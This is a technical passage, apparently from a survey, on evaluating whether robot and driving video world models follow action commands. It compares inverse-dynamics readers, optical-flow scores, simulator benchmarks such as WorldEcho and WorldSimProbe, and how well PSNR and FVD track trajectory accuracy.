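An intervention test shows whether a rollout changes with the command. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) can then estimate from the video which action the rollout shows. The tester trains the IDM on real video with recorded actions, freezes it, applies it to rollouts and compares its estimates with the commands. If the command was "10 mm to the right" and the IDM estimates 4 mm to the right, the world model probably responded too weakly.

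This comparison can detect wrong directions and wrong distances. It also needs no reference video, so the tester can use commands that nobody has recorded from that starting point. But the result depends on two networks, and the error alone does not show which one caused it.

### R² and the Action Error Ratio

R², which the 2019 study of BAIR used, compares the reader's errors with the spread of the commands:

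R² = 1 − Σ(command − estimate)² / Σ(command − average command)²

Rigter, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *AVID*, used a different summary, the Action Error Ratio:

ratio = reader's error on generated video / reader's error on real video

If the reader's error is 2 mm on real video and 3 mm on generated video, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the reader recovers commands as accurately from generated video as from real video.

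The ratio for a model that ignores its actions depends on how much the commands vary. Suppose the commands move a gripper 10 mm left or right equally often, and the reader adds a root-mean-square error of 2 mm.

| Gripper model | Error | R² | Action Error Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2.0 mm | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Right direction, only 8 mm | 2.8 mm | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| Never moves | 10.2 mm | −0.04 | 5.1 |
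| Coin-flipping | 14.3 mm | −1.04 | 7.1 |
| Reversing | 20.1 mm | −3.04 | 10.0 |

The model that never moves has an error close to 10 mm, which is the spread of the commands. The coin-flipping model does worse because it is wrong by 20 mm half the time.

The same motionless model would have a ratio of about 10 if the reader's error on real video were 1 mm instead of 2 mm, so ratios from different readers are not comparable. A bad reader also makes models look better than they are. If the reader always estimates the average command, its error is 10 mm on all videos, real or generated, and every model gets a perfect ratio of 1. Testers should therefore also report the reader's R² on real video, which would be 0 in this case.

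Rigter and colleagues tested ways of adding actions to a pretrained video generator, using 1,024 held-out clips for each dataset. One, AVID, is a small network that corrects the generator's output. Another, ControlNet, adds a trainable copy of part of the generator. They also trained a model from scratch, and fine-tuned the generator on written descriptions of the clips instead of motor commands.

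| Dataset | Model | Action Error Ratio | FVD | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | AVID | 1.154 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| CoinRun | From scratch, with actions | 1.216 | 31.3 | 20.9 |
| CoinRun | ControlNet | 1.418 | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| CoinRun | Original generator, no actions | 3.855 | 204.0 | 17.3 |
| RT-1 | From scratch, with actions | 1.384 | 24.9 | 24.6 |
| RT-1 | AVID | 1.609 | 39.3 | 25.3 |
| RT-1 | Fine-tuned on text only | 3.859 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
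| RT-1 | Original generator, no actions | 4.183 | 237.6 | 20.6 |

On CoinRun, ControlNet beat the model trained from scratch on FVD, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, but had a worse Action Error Ratio. The test commands were random key presses, so no model could predict them from the scene. The ratio can't show whether ControlNet followed the keys less well or generated frames that caused errors in the model used to recover the actions.

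On the robot data, the text-only model had a better FVD than AVID but more than twice its ratio (3.859 versus 1.609). The text-only model draws the robot reasonably well without knowing the motor commands, so its ratio is a useful reference for interpreting AVID's, which lies about a fifth of the way from 1 to 3.859.

### Reading a car's path

In driving, the camera moves with the car, so an estimator can infer the car's path from how the view changes. Earlier driving models had used estimators that were not public. *ACT-BENCH* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) released one, along with a test set of 2,286 pairs. Each pair contains a short clip from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, and a path for the car to follow. The paths cover nine kinds of manoeuvre, such as curving left, stopping and accelerating.

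Their reader watches about four seconds of video, names the manoeuvre and estimates the path. The benchmark reports how often the named manoeuvre matches the instruction, and the average distance between the instructed and estimated positions. Arai and colleagues compared Vista, an existing model, with their own model, Terra:

| Video | Manoeuvre matches | Average path error | Error at the end of the path |
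|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 94.03% | 0.81 m | 1.59 m |
| Terra | 44.11% | 3.98 m | 8.21 m |
| Vista | 30.72% | 4.50 m | 8.66 m |

Both models were poor at following instructions. In 541 of the 2,286 pairs, the instruction is to drive straight on at constant speed, so a model that always did this would match the instruction in about 24% of pairs. Vista was not far above that. Terra may have done better partly because it accepts a new command at every frame, while Vista accepts only one for every 22 frames.

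The result for real video is probably too optimistic. Arai and colleagues cut the recordings into overlapping clips, each starting one frame after the last, and say they chose the validation clips at random. If they did not separate the clips by drive, a validation clip could share nearly all its frames with a training clip. The reader also has no label for moving sideways within the road, although it is the requested action in 307 pairs. If the match rate includes those pairs, even a perfect model can't exceed about 87%.

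The choice of reader matters a great deal. DROID-SLAM, a general method for reconstructing a camera's path, had an average error of 7.52 m on the same real clips. That is larger than either model's error in the table, so DROID-SLAM could not have measured those errors usefully. It was more accurate than the specialised reader for parked cars, however, with an error of 0.06 m against 0.76 m, which shows that a single average can hide a weakness on one kind of action.

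Path error can also combine different kinds of mistakes. When the instruction was to curve left, the car in Vista's videos tended to go almost straight, while the car in Terra's curved but often covered the wrong distance. Vista still had the smaller average path error on these clips, 3.59 m against 3.82 m. The car's path also leaves out other traffic. In one generated video that Arai and colleagues show, the camera car was instructed to stop and the car ahead stopped too, an error that the camera's path would not reveal.

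### Separating the path from the timing

*WorldOlympiad 2.0* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates path errors from timing errors in robot videos. Its method, Continuous Action Evaluation, tracks points on the object the robot handles, uses estimated depth to place them in three dimensions, and compares the object's movement with that in a reference video. It does not estimate motor commands.

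Both of its scores use the same formula:

S(f, g) = 1 − ‖f − g‖ / (‖f‖ + ‖g‖)

Here f describes the reference, g describes the rollout, and ‖f‖ is the square root of the integral of |f|². For the path score, f and g are positions relative to the reference's starting point, compared at the same fraction of each path's total length, regardless of how long each took to get there. For the velocity score, f and g are velocities at the same moment.

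Wang and colleagues checked the scores on an artificial curve with known errors:

| Change to the movement | Path score | Velocity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Waits two seconds, then moves | 1.000 | 0.677 |
| Shifted by 5 cm throughout | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Half as far | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Turns back partway | 0.632 | 0.304 |
| Opposite direction | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No movement | 0.000 | 0.000 |

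A late movement thus lowers only the velocity score, while a constant offset lowers only the path score. An object that moves half as far or twice as far as it should gets 0.667 on both. The scores also can't distinguish a reversed movement from no movement. A model that picks the direction at random averages 0.5, as does one that always moves the object in the right direction but only a third of the way, so a tester should look at individual clips as well as the average.

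In a recorded bowl-stacking task, one model's rollout scored 0.603 for path and 0.297 for velocity, so timing was the larger problem. The reference video ran at 30 frames per second and the rollout at 10, but Wang and colleagues did not have to convert either one because their method treats movement as continuous.

The comparison of five models does not directly test action faithfulness, because the models received a written instruction instead of an action sequence. A model could lose points for completing the task by another valid route. GR00T had the highest overall benchmark score (0.643) but the lowest path score (0.239) and velocity score (0.146). Its rollouts came from a simulator executing its predicted actions, so their visual quality was little evidence of whether those actions reproduced the reference.

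If a world model accepts motor commands, a tester can give it the commands from a recording and use that recording as the reference. A low score then counts against the model, but it still measures the object's path, not the arm's. On a shared set of tasks, three models for two-armed robots had almost identical path scores, from 0.242 to 0.246. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to missed grasps, which left the objects nearly still. An arm can follow most of its command, miss a cup by a centimetre and score zero, so a tester needs a separate measure of the arm's motion to locate the fault.

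The checks on the artificial curve also leave out errors in tracking and depth estimation. A tester can measure these errors by scoring two recordings of the same command, executed from the same start, against each other. The result is a realistic upper limit for the model's score.

### When the reader guesses from the scene

A reader should infer the action from the movement between frames, but it may learn to guess the action from the scene instead. In the earlier example, operators reached for the cup in 95 of 100 clips. A reader that always answers "cup" is right on 95% of similar real clips. Its answer also matches the command on 95% of rollouts from a model that ignores actions, so the tester may wrongly conclude that the model follows its commands.

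Training the reader on a particular robot and setting can cause a subtler version of this. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* that a reader trained on the test environment may compensate for distorted video. If the generated gripper is in an impossible pose, the reader may still estimate the action that usually occurs at that point.

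A tester can check whether the reader is guessing from the scene by giving it the starting frame twice. Nothing moves between the two frames, so a reader that measures changes in position should return zero. If it returns the usual movement for that scene, it is guessing. This check does not suit commands that specify absolute joint angles, because a single frame already shows the arm's pose. For those, the tester can use pairs of real recordings that begin in the same scene but show different actions.

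### When the motion or the picture is unfamiliar

A reader can also fail on a video that shows exactly the right action. *WorldSimProbe* trained its reader on standard task demonstrations, then applied it to correct simulator videos of three kinds of command. Some came from experts, some from a policy early in its training, and some from a different task. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered commands:

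| Source of commands | Correct simulator video | Generated video | Generated / simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.90 |
| Early policy | 0.156 | 0.158 | 1.01 |
| Another task | 0.283 | 0.307 | 1.08 |

On correct video, the error was 3.1 times as high for the early policy as for experts, and 5.6 times as high for commands from another task. The world models did not generate those videos, so they could not have caused this increase. A tester who saw only the errors on generated video might blame the models for the whole increase there.

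The Action Error Ratio divides by the error on correct video, which creates the opposite problem. All three ratios are close to 1, which would suggest nearly perfect models, but human raters judged that only 42.2% of the generated videos in the last two groups followed the commands. The division corrects for the reader's average error but can't recover information that the reader failed to extract.

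This reader was a small network and took pairs of frames at 84 × 84 pixels as input. A larger one with more varied training should do better. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs, AoE, on 9,637 hours of robot data and tested it by executing the recovered actions. In RoboTwin, actions recovered from recordings of unseen tasks succeeded 65.3% of the time in the easier setting, against 66.7% for replaying the true actions. In LIBERO, the figures were 57.0% and 72.3%. The gap was widest on long tasks, 29.2% against 57.8%, perhaps because small errors accumulate.

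Even this method of recovering actions failed on noisy images. When Zhao and colleagues replayed the true actions in noisy versions of LIBERO, 83.8% of the replays succeeded, but none succeeded with actions recovered from noisy recordings. The recordings showed the right movements, so the recovery method caused the failure.

Actions recovered from two world models' rollouts on unseen tasks succeeded on the first attempt less than 2% of the time. The comparison with clean recordings shows that AoE can handle new tasks, so the generated videos probably account for much of the failure. But the comparison doesn't show that AoE can recover actions from video with a generator's particular defects. The same uncertainty applies to the machine test by Fan and colleagues. In both tests, the models received written instructions, so the results don't show whether the video follows a supplied command.

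### When the model and the reader share a private code

A reader trained to recover actions from a world model's own output, like those in the 2019 study, can learn any regular trace that the command leaves in the video. For example, it could learn that a slightly brighter corner means "left" even though the gripper never moves. Training a single reader on real video and then freezing it prevents it from learning such traces.

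A code can still develop in the other direction if the world model is trained using the reader's output. Zhao and colleagues did this to improve their world models. They passed generated frames through the frozen AoE, compared the recovered actions with those recovered from the recording and with the true actions, and adjusted the world model to reduce the differences. Success with the recovered actions rose from near zero to as much as 47.0%.

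This may well be a real improvement in how the videos show the gripper. But AoE both supplied the training signal and recovered the actions in the test, so the models could also have learned visual patterns that only AoE decodes correctly. Zhao and colleagues report that the same training also improved models that produce robot actions directly, without AoE at the time of control, which counts against such patterns being the whole explanation. A better test for the videos would be to recover the actions with a model that has a different design and different training data.

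### Comparing the robot's motion directly

When a simulator can show what a command really does, a tester can avoid estimating the command and compare the robot's motion in the two videos. *WorldSimProbe* calls its version Robot-Masked Flow Alignment. It works as follows:

1. Execute the commands in the simulator and give the same commands and starting image to the world model.
2. Sample both videos at five frames per second and estimate the optical flow between consecutive frames.
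3. Find the robot arm's pixels in the simulator video and keep those that move by more than 0.25 pixel.
4. At these pixels, calculate E, the root-mean-square difference between the two flows, and R, the root-mean-square flow in the simulator video, over windows of two seconds.
5. Calculate the score for each window and average.

The score for one window is

100 × max(0, 1 − E / max(R, 3.16))

Both flows are in pixels on a 160 × 120 grid. The constant 3.16 limits the effect of noise when the arm hardly moves. It also makes the score lenient for slow motion, as this example shows for an arm that stays within the scored region:

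| Motion in the rollout | Score if the arm should move 10 pixels | Score if the arm should move 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Half as far | 50 | 84 |
| None | 0 | 68 |
| Same distance, wrong way | 0 | 37 |

An arm moving 3.16 pixels per step would cross the frame in about ten seconds, so careful manipulation is often slower. A tester should score a frozen video on the same clips and report the result as the baseline.

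The score also omits robot pixels that show no motion in the simulator video, so it does not penalize motion there when the arm should be at rest. A zero-action test has to cover this case. Because the score compares the same pixels in both videos, it can stay low after the generated arm drifts from its correct position, even if the arm's later movements are right.

Picture quality also has some effect on the score. *WorldSimProbe* took 50 correct simulator videos and degraded either the robot or an equal area of background with blur or loss of texture. Degrading the robot lowered the score by 30.6 points on average, compared with 7.9 for the background. This confirms that the score depends mainly on the robot, but it also means that a model that draws the arm poorly can lose about 30 points even if it follows its commands perfectly.

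### How the methods compared with human ratings

*WorldSimProbe* used its 750 human-rated rollouts to compare this flow score with the IDM and a vision-language judge. The rollouts came from six models, with 250 for each of the three kinds of command. The table combines the early-policy commands and those from another task as "diverse":

| Method | Measure of agreement with humans | Expert commands | Diverse commands |
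|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rank correlation | 0.759 | 0.284 |
| Flow score | Rank correlation | 0.801 | 0.750 |
| Vision-language judge | Share of matching yes-or-no verdicts | 0.883 | 0.450 |

On expert commands, the IDM and the flow score were about equally good. On diverse commands, the IDM's correlation fell to 0.284, while the flow score's correlation stayed at 0.750. Validating only on expert demonstrations would not have revealed this difference.

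The judge accepted 91.7% of the diverse rollouts, while humans accepted 42.2%. It agreed with humans on 45.0% of them, barely more than the 42.2% it would have reached by accepting every rollout. These percentages imply that it accepted about 93% of the rollouts that humans accepted and about 90% of those that humans rejected, so its verdict on a diverse rollout was almost no use for predicting the human verdict.

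The comparison favours the flow score somewhat. The raters saw the simulator video beside each rollout, and the flow score used the same video as its reference, while the IDM was given only the rollout. *WorldSimProbe* also correlated human ratings with the IDM's raw error, which was much higher for some kinds of command even on correct video. Mixing these kinds of command can lower the correlation, and a correction for each clip might have recovered part of the loss. The result is strong evidence against using a small IDM trained on demonstrations to judge unfamiliar commands, but weaker evidence against IDMs in general.

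### Checking a reader before using it

The following checks use recordings or simulator videos in which the right action is known:

1. Train the reader only on real or simulated video, keep whole episodes out of training for the checks, and use the same frozen reader for every world model.
2. Measure its error on correct video of the commands that the test will use. Report the results separately for expert and unfamiliar commands, and compare each error with the spread of the commands. If R² is near zero for one group, leave that group out or train a better reader.
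3. Look for guessing with repeated frames and with different actions recorded in the same scene.
4. Add the defects that appear in the rollouts, such as blur, noise and compression, to correct videos. If the error rises sharply, a high error on the rollouts is not evidence that the model ignored its commands.
5. Apply the reader to a model that receives no actions but produces pictures of similar quality. This gives the error to expect when a model ignores its commands.
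6. Have people rate a sample of rollouts against reference videos, including rollouts of unfamiliar commands, and check that the reader's errors rank them in a similar order.
7. If a world model trained against one reader, evaluate it with another. Where a simulator is available, use the flow score too, and watch the clips on which the two methods disagree.

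## Testing unfamiliar actions against a simulator

Expert demonstrations are a weak test of action faithfulness, because a model can predict most of their commands from the scene. Nam and colleagues add that two models can make the same predictions for every combination of situation and action in the training data and still make different predictions for new combinations. Accuracy on demonstrations doesn't show which model is right about the new combinations.

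A physics simulator lets the tester choose the commands. The tester saves the state of a simulated scene, executes an action sequence and records the video, then restores the state and executes a different sequence. Nobody can reset the objects on a real table this exactly. Each sequence gets its own reference video, even if the robot misses or knocks something over. The simulator also records contacts and exact positions, which a camera may not show.

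To ensure that the robot can execute the commands, *WorldSimProbe* keeps a sequence only if the simulated controller accepts all of it, the arm stays within its limits and no unintended collision occurs. This makes the test fair, but testing how a model handles accidental collisions requires a separate set of sequences.

A command can also be familiar on its own but unfamiliar in combination with the scene. Nam and colleagues built a benchmark, AnyGoal, from new goals in familiar environments. In one task, the agent from Push-T has to avoid the T-shaped block instead of pushing it. They checked that the positions and actions in each new task were common in the training data but rarely occurred together. To rule out unfamiliar images as the cause of failure, they also tested models that received exact positions instead of images. These models' prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten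 to a thousand in tasks that required contact, and much less in tasks with free movement. A tester should therefore report the two kinds of task separately.

### How WorldEcho chooses and scores its commands

Chen and colleagues introduced WorldEcho in August 2026. It contains 1,750 queries, each consisting of a start and an action sequence, from 50 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The queries fall into five categories:

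| Category | Source of the commands |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated action | The expert's own sequence for this start |
| Cross-state replay | An expert's sequence for a different start |
| Local perturbation | An expert's sequence with small changes |
| Policy rollout | A learned policy |
| Feasible-space sampling | The wider range of actions the robot can execute |

The last four are off-expert. In a cross-state replay, for example, the arm may close its gripper where the cup stood in another scene, so the correct video shows it grasping nothing.

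Each rollout must first pass all four parts of a visual check. Programs measure image quality and smoothness of motion and detect the grippers, while a vision-language judge checks for blurred, broken or vanishing arms. The check is deliberately lenient. In tests on 15 clips per part, it accepted 90–100% of the clips that people accepted but rejected only 50–80% of those that people rejected.

An IDM then estimates each gripper's position and rotation, frame by frame, in both the rollout and the simulator's video. The difference between two poses is

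d = √(w_p² × distance² + w_R² × angle²)

where w_p and w_R set how much position and rotation count. Dynamic time warping matches the frames of the two videos in order, but lets one frame match several in the other video, and looks for the matching with the smallest total difference. The raw trajectory error is the average d over the matched frames. Chen and colleagues report it in metre-equivalents, because it combines distance with rotation.

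Time warping reduces the penalty for some timing errors. An arm that starts late but catches up can have an error close to zero, though any part of the movement it never completes still counts. The error also depends on how far the arm should move. When a gripper should move 20 mm in a straight line at a steady speed, a frozen video has an average position error of at most 10 mm, or 0.010. That is lower than the average error of any model in the results below, so a tester should also score a frozen video on the same queries.

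On the 1,750 reference videos, where the true poses are known, the IDM's average error was 3.28 mm in position and 1.42 degrees in rotation. This suggests that it is far more reliable than the small IDM in *WorldSimProbe*, which failed on unfamiliar commands. But these averages combine all five categories, so they could hide larger errors on unfamiliar commands. They also don't cover generated video, for which the evidence is a comparison with human ratings of 40 clips. Clips with lower trajectory error tended to receive higher ratings (rank correlation −0.83).

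A rollout that fails the visual check gets a fixed error of 0.3, whatever its motion. The main score, the gated error, is therefore approximately

(share that pass) × (their average trajectory error) + 0.3 × (share that fail)

Each percentage point of failures contributes 0.003.

### Results on the 1,750 queries

All six models that Chen and colleagues trained on expert demonstrations did worse on off-expert queries, with gated error rising by 0.022 to 0.048 m. The models produced more broken videos, raising the share of visual failures by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points, and less accurate movements, raising the raw trajectory error by 0.010 to 0.035 m. With a penalty of 0.3 per failure, the extra visual failures add roughly 0.010 to 0.021 to the gated error.

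Training on off-expert actions as well didn't remove the difference. A version of Chen and colleagues' WorldSync trained this way had the lowest gated error overall, but its error still rose from 0.0058 on demonstrated actions to 0.0103 on cross-state replay and 0.0213 on feasible-space sampling.

The visual check is a poor substitute for measuring the trajectory. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues compared nine ways of feeding actions into the same video generator. With each method, 96% to 99% of rollouts passed the check, but the highest raw trajectory error was 2.5 times the lowest.

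They also trained each of the six models a second time, on expert and off-expert actions together. In each cell below, the first figure is for expert training and the second for wider training:

| Model | Raw error | Passed visual check | Gated error | PSNR | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlWorld | 0.0266 → 0.0210 | 95.8% → 97.0% | 0.0379 → 0.0293 | 19.41 → 20.83 | 113.6 → 69.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.0190 → 0.0127 | 87.1% → 88.8% | 0.0551 → 0.0445 | 21.10 → 22.95 | 95.7 → 51.9 |
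| Cosmos3 | 0.0572 → 0.0419 | 82.5% → 85.1% | 0.0989 → 0.0799 | 14.45 → 15.10 | 122.6 → 86.4 |
| DreamDojo | 0.0210 → 0.0151 | 96.3% → 97.0% | 0.0313 → 0.0237 | 20.49 → 21.17 | 81.8 → 30.8 |
| Motus | 0.0548 → 0.0292 | 91.9% → 97.1% | 0.0708 → 0.0371 | 17.21 → 19.22 | 106.8 → 68.8 |
| LingBotVA | 0.0473 → 0.0340 | 95.6% → 96.1% | 0.0572 → 0.0446 | 16.54 → 17.60 | 128.2 → 81.2 |

### Where PSNR and FVD agreed with the trajectories

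Wider training improved every score for every model in the table. Models with better visual-quality scores also tended to have higher trajectory accuracy. Across these 12 versions and two of WorldSync, the rank correlation with raw trajectory accuracy is about 0.97 for PSNR and about 0.79 for FVD. These results are strong evidence against the claim that visual-quality metrics can't be used to judge whether a model follows its actions.

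For PSNR, the agreement follows from the design of the test. PSNR compares each rollout with a video of the same command, and many of these commands are hard to guess from the scene. A model that shows the expert's usual motion puts the arm in the wrong place and gets a lower PSNR, even though that motion would put the arm in the right place on expert demonstrations.

FVD doesn't measure whether a rollout matches its command, but it does rise when the overall mix of movements is wrong. A model that shows expert-like motion under off-expert commands produces too many expert-like videos, which raises its FVD. The coin-flipping gripper model's FVD likewise rose when 80% of the test commands were "right". This is consistent with the earlier proof about FVD, which concerned a model that ignores the command but shows every movement in the right proportions. WorldEcho's comparison doesn't include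 such a model.

Picture quality probably explains part of the agreement. The share of rollouts that passed the visual check rose for all six models, and fewer broken arms should improve PSNR and FVD even if the arms do not follow their commands any better. The models also differ greatly in overall quality. Cosmos3 had the worst PSNR and the worst trajectories. This strengthens the correlation but does not show that PSNR can detect a small error in an otherwise good video.

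### Where they disagreed

A smaller experiment gave a different result for PSNR. Chen and colleagues trained versions of WorldSync for the same number of steps, first changing the data and then adding two training signals. One signal, "paired actions", teaches the model how the video should change when only the action changes. The other trains the model's internal features to predict the gripper's movement.

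| Version | Raw error | PSNR | LPIPS | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 0.0314 | 21.23 | 0.1154 | 175.1 |
| Wider data | 0.0204 | 20.66 | 0.1087 | 141.1 |
| Wider data, paired actions | 0.0176 | 21.05 | 0.0963 | 125.9 |
| Wider data, gripper prediction | 0.0172 | 21.30 | 0.0962 | 118.8 |
| Wider data, both signals | 0.0138 | 22.33 | 0.0830 | 105.8 |

Training on wider data cut the raw trajectory error by 35%, but PSNR fell from 21.23 to 20.66 dB, so a tester choosing by PSNR would have picked the expert-only version. LPIPS and FVD improved, and SSIM improved slightly. Across the later versions, which used the same wider data, PSNR rose as the trajectory error fell. But the first and fourth versions are within 0.1 dB of each other in PSNR, while the fourth has little more than half the trajectory error of the first.

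PSNR can fall in this way because it averages error over the whole frame. A drop from 21.23 to 20.66 dB corresponds to a rise in mean squared error from about 0.0075 to 0.0086. Suppose the misplaced arm accounted for 0.0010 of the original error, and wider data reduced this by 35%, to 0.00065. Error in the rest of the picture would then only have to rise from 0.0065 to about 0.0079 to produce the observed drop. It might well have risen, because the same number of training steps had to cover more kinds of scene and movement.

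Timing is another possible cause. PSNR compares frames at the same moment, so an arm that follows the right path slightly late lowers PSNR but barely affects trajectory accuracy. A sharp arm in nearly the right place can also have a larger squared error than a blurred one, which would be consistent with the improvement in LPIPS. The experiment doesn't show which of these effects caused PSNR to fall.

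Chen and colleagues also added the off-expert data one kind at a time. The raw error fell from 0.0314 to 0.0282 with feasible-space samples, to 0.0270 with local perturbations, to 0.0242 with cross-state replays and to 0.0204 with policy rollouts. Policy rollouts gave the largest improvement, but that might have been different if the data had been added in another order. The comparison of expert and wider data also covered few tasks, ten according to the main text but four according to the appendix, which gives the same figures.

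A model's rank can depend on the size of the penalty for broken videos. Of the eight models given wider training, Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest raw error (0.0127) and the highest PSNR, but it ranked sixth on gated error. It failed the visual check in 11.2% of rollouts, and the penalty of 0.3 per failed rollout contributed 0.3 × 0.112 = 0.034 of its gated error of 0.0445. With a penalty of 0.1, its gated error would be about 0.022 and it would rank fourth.

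PSNR changes little if such failures affect only a few rollouts or a small part of the frame. The trajectory error may not reflect them either, since the IDM still returns an estimate for a distorted arm. A heavy penalty makes sense if a broken video is useless to the policy that takes it as input. But the size of the penalty is a choice, so a tester should report the raw error and the pass rate beside the gated score.

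### From arm motion to contact

*WorldSimProbe* tested its six models on more than ten times as many cases, 18,608, from three simulators. Of its five suites, the one on local calibration makes small changes to a command. The others test four further abilities:

- Global trajectories: the robot executes a complete action sequence from a different task. This is like WorldEcho's cross-state replay, but the new scene also belongs to another task.
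- Action sources: the commands come from experts, five human operators and a learned policy at an early and a late stage of training, all in the same scenes.
- Interaction grounding: the robot moves without touching a particular object, which should stay still.
- Interaction dynamics: the robot performs one of eight actions on an object, such as pushing or dropping it.

The first two use the robot-masked flow score, which compares the arm's movement in the rollout with its movement in the simulator. The table gives each model's average over the three simulators, on a scale from 0 to 100.

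| Model | Global trajectories | Action sources | Interaction grounding | Interaction dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 69.0 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 22.8 |
| Ctrl-World | 63.6 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 22.9 |
| IRASim | 61.4 | 55.7 | 55.5 | 19.8 |
| BWM | 60.7 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 21.2 |
| Cosmos-3-Nano | 59.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 22.1 |
| DreamDojo | 56.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 23.4 |

The columns use different measures, so scores can't be compared across them. The ranking of the models also changes from suite to suite. DreamDojo, for example, is last on global trajectories but first, by a small margin, on interaction dynamics.

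On RoboTwin, *WorldSimProbe* sorted the global trajectories into ten groups by how far the borrowed arm motion departed from the usual motion for the task in the scene. Fidelity fell for all six models as the departure grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.433. A model that partly replaces an unusual command with the scene's usual motion would produce this pattern. But unusual movements are also harder to draw. Image quality fell further below the reference videos in this suite than in any other, and the flow score drops when the arm is badly drawn. The correlation therefore can't show how much of the decline comes from ignoring the command.

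A world model's accuracy can vary with the policy issuing the commands, even when the tasks are the same. On RoboTwin, all six models scored 10.8 to 16.1 points higher on commands from the late policy than on those from the early one. This could distort comparisons between policies inside a world model, since the weaker policy's rollouts are less accurate.

The grounding suite tests whether objects in the generated video move without contact. *WorldSimProbe* creates cases where the robot doesn't touch a given object in three ways, and uses the simulator to confirm that there is no contact. A tracking program then follows the object through the rollout. The model passes if the object moves no more than 10 pixels in a 256 × 256 frame and the robot moves enough to show that the video isn't frozen.

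| Change to the original task | Average score | A model that shows the scene's usual motion |
|---|---|---|
| Add another object | 75.0 | Passes |
| Move the target out of the robot's path | 54.5 | Fails, because the robot reaches for the target |
| Keep the grippers open | 38.6 | Fails, because the robot picks up the target |

The extra-object case is easier because the supplied action is still the expert's action for the original target, so a model can pass by showing the usual task and leaving the new object alone. The open-gripper case is a clearer test because the arm follows its normal path but can't pick anything up, so the model has to use the gripper command to predict the outcome correctly. Cosmos-3-Nano scored only 23.0 on this case, and the best model, Ctrl-World, scored 56.1.

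These scores include some other failures, such as an arm that hardly moves, but the main problem seems to be invented contact. When *WorldSimProbe* examined 50 grounding failures by eye, all 50 showed an interaction that should not have happened, and none showed an object failing to respond to real contact.

For interaction dynamics, a vision-language model acts as the judge. It is given 12 frames, but not the command, and has to identify which of the eight actions took place. The robot's movement and the object's response must both match the action. Depending on the model that generated the rollouts, the judge recognised tapping in 41–57% of them, pulling in 3–16%, rotating in 3–13% and shaking in 0–1%. The judge's answers matched human labels in at least 93% of cases, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of these failures. But that figure covers all the actions together, and 12 frames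 may be too few to show an object being shaken back and forth. The suite also tests only the type of interaction, so a push that moves the cup half as far as it should would still count as a push.

### Matching models with different controls

A robot model usually accepts numbers that specify movement. Game-like models accept keys, camera movements or both, and may generate a different number of frames per second. The models therefore cannot all receive the same input.

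Hu, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) address this in *WMEVAL* by matching actions by meaning and duration. Their benchmark has nine scenes built in Unity, a game engine that also simulates physics. They write each command in general terms, such as "roll the ball forward for two seconds". A small adapter for each model translates the command into the closest control the model offers and holds it for the right number of frames. Two seconds is 32 frames for a model that generates 16 frames per second, and 48 for one that generates 24.

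Hu and colleagues test a model only on actions that its controls can specify. Waypoint-1.5 can move only a first-person camera, so it has no score in many of the tests. In a scene where the user must push a ball into a structure, they don't accept a text prompt in place of the push, because text doesn't specify the force.

The adapter can also introduce errors. Unity accepts any force between −1 and 1, but a key is either pressed or not. If one key press moves a character faster than the Unity command does, the character will travel too far in the rollout even when the model responds to the key correctly. Before attributing a wrong distance to the model, a tester should measure how far one key press moves the character in a familiar scene and adjust the adapter.

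Hu and colleagues separate the initial response from what follows. One score compares the direction of motion with the command (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). Another measures the motion's relative error against Unity's video, where lower is better.

| Scene | Model | Agreement with command | Error against Unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRoller | Project Genie | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| BallRoller | LingBot-World | 1.00 | 0.16 |
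| MirrorRollingBall | Project Genie | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| MirrorRollingBall | LingBot-World | 1.00 | 0.49 |

In BallRoller, Project Genie often generated motion in the wrong direction. In MirrorRollingBall, both models generated motion in the commanded direction, but it then diverged from the correct motion. A test that checked only direction would have missed the error in MirrorRollingBall.

A command can also act on the wrong thing. In a driving scene, Matrix-Game 2.0 responded to "forward" by moving the camera past the parked car instead of moving the car. The video looked as if it followed the command, but the car ended 29.65 m from where it should have been.

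Hu and colleagues argue that perceptual scores hide such failures, but their evidence is mixed. Around moments of contact in BallRoller, LingBot-World had a better LPIPS than Project Genie (0.38 against 0.56), which agrees with the control test. In a scene where a rolling ball sets off a row of dominoes, the two models had almost the same LPIPS (0.61 and 0.60). Project Genie showed the complete chain of events in only 3 of 15 rollouts, but they give no such count for LingBot-World, so it isn't clear that the models differed in a way LPIPS failed to reflect. The clearest evidence comes from a test with a moving bottle of liquid. HY-WorldPlay drew the bottle at about half its proper size but still had a much better LPIPS than Project Genie (0.300 against 0.624), because the background matched well and dominated the score.

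The domino test also shows why a tester should score the simulator's own video. The judge found the complete chain in only 13 of 15 Unity videos, so 13 is a more realistic ceiling for a model's score than 15.

### What simulator results leave open

A model that learned from real video usually needs further training before it can predict a simulator's images and accept its commands. WorldEcho and *WorldSimProbe* both trained every model this way. Their scores therefore apply to the retrained versions, and the version a developer uses with a real robot may follow its actions better or worse.

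The simulator can also be wrong. It approximates friction and contact, so a real cup might slip where the simulated one stays in the gripper. A model that correctly predicted the slip would lose points. *WorldSimProbe* lists soft objects and interactions among several objects as future work. Hu and colleagues model liquid with a simple sloshing formula rather than a full fluid simulation.

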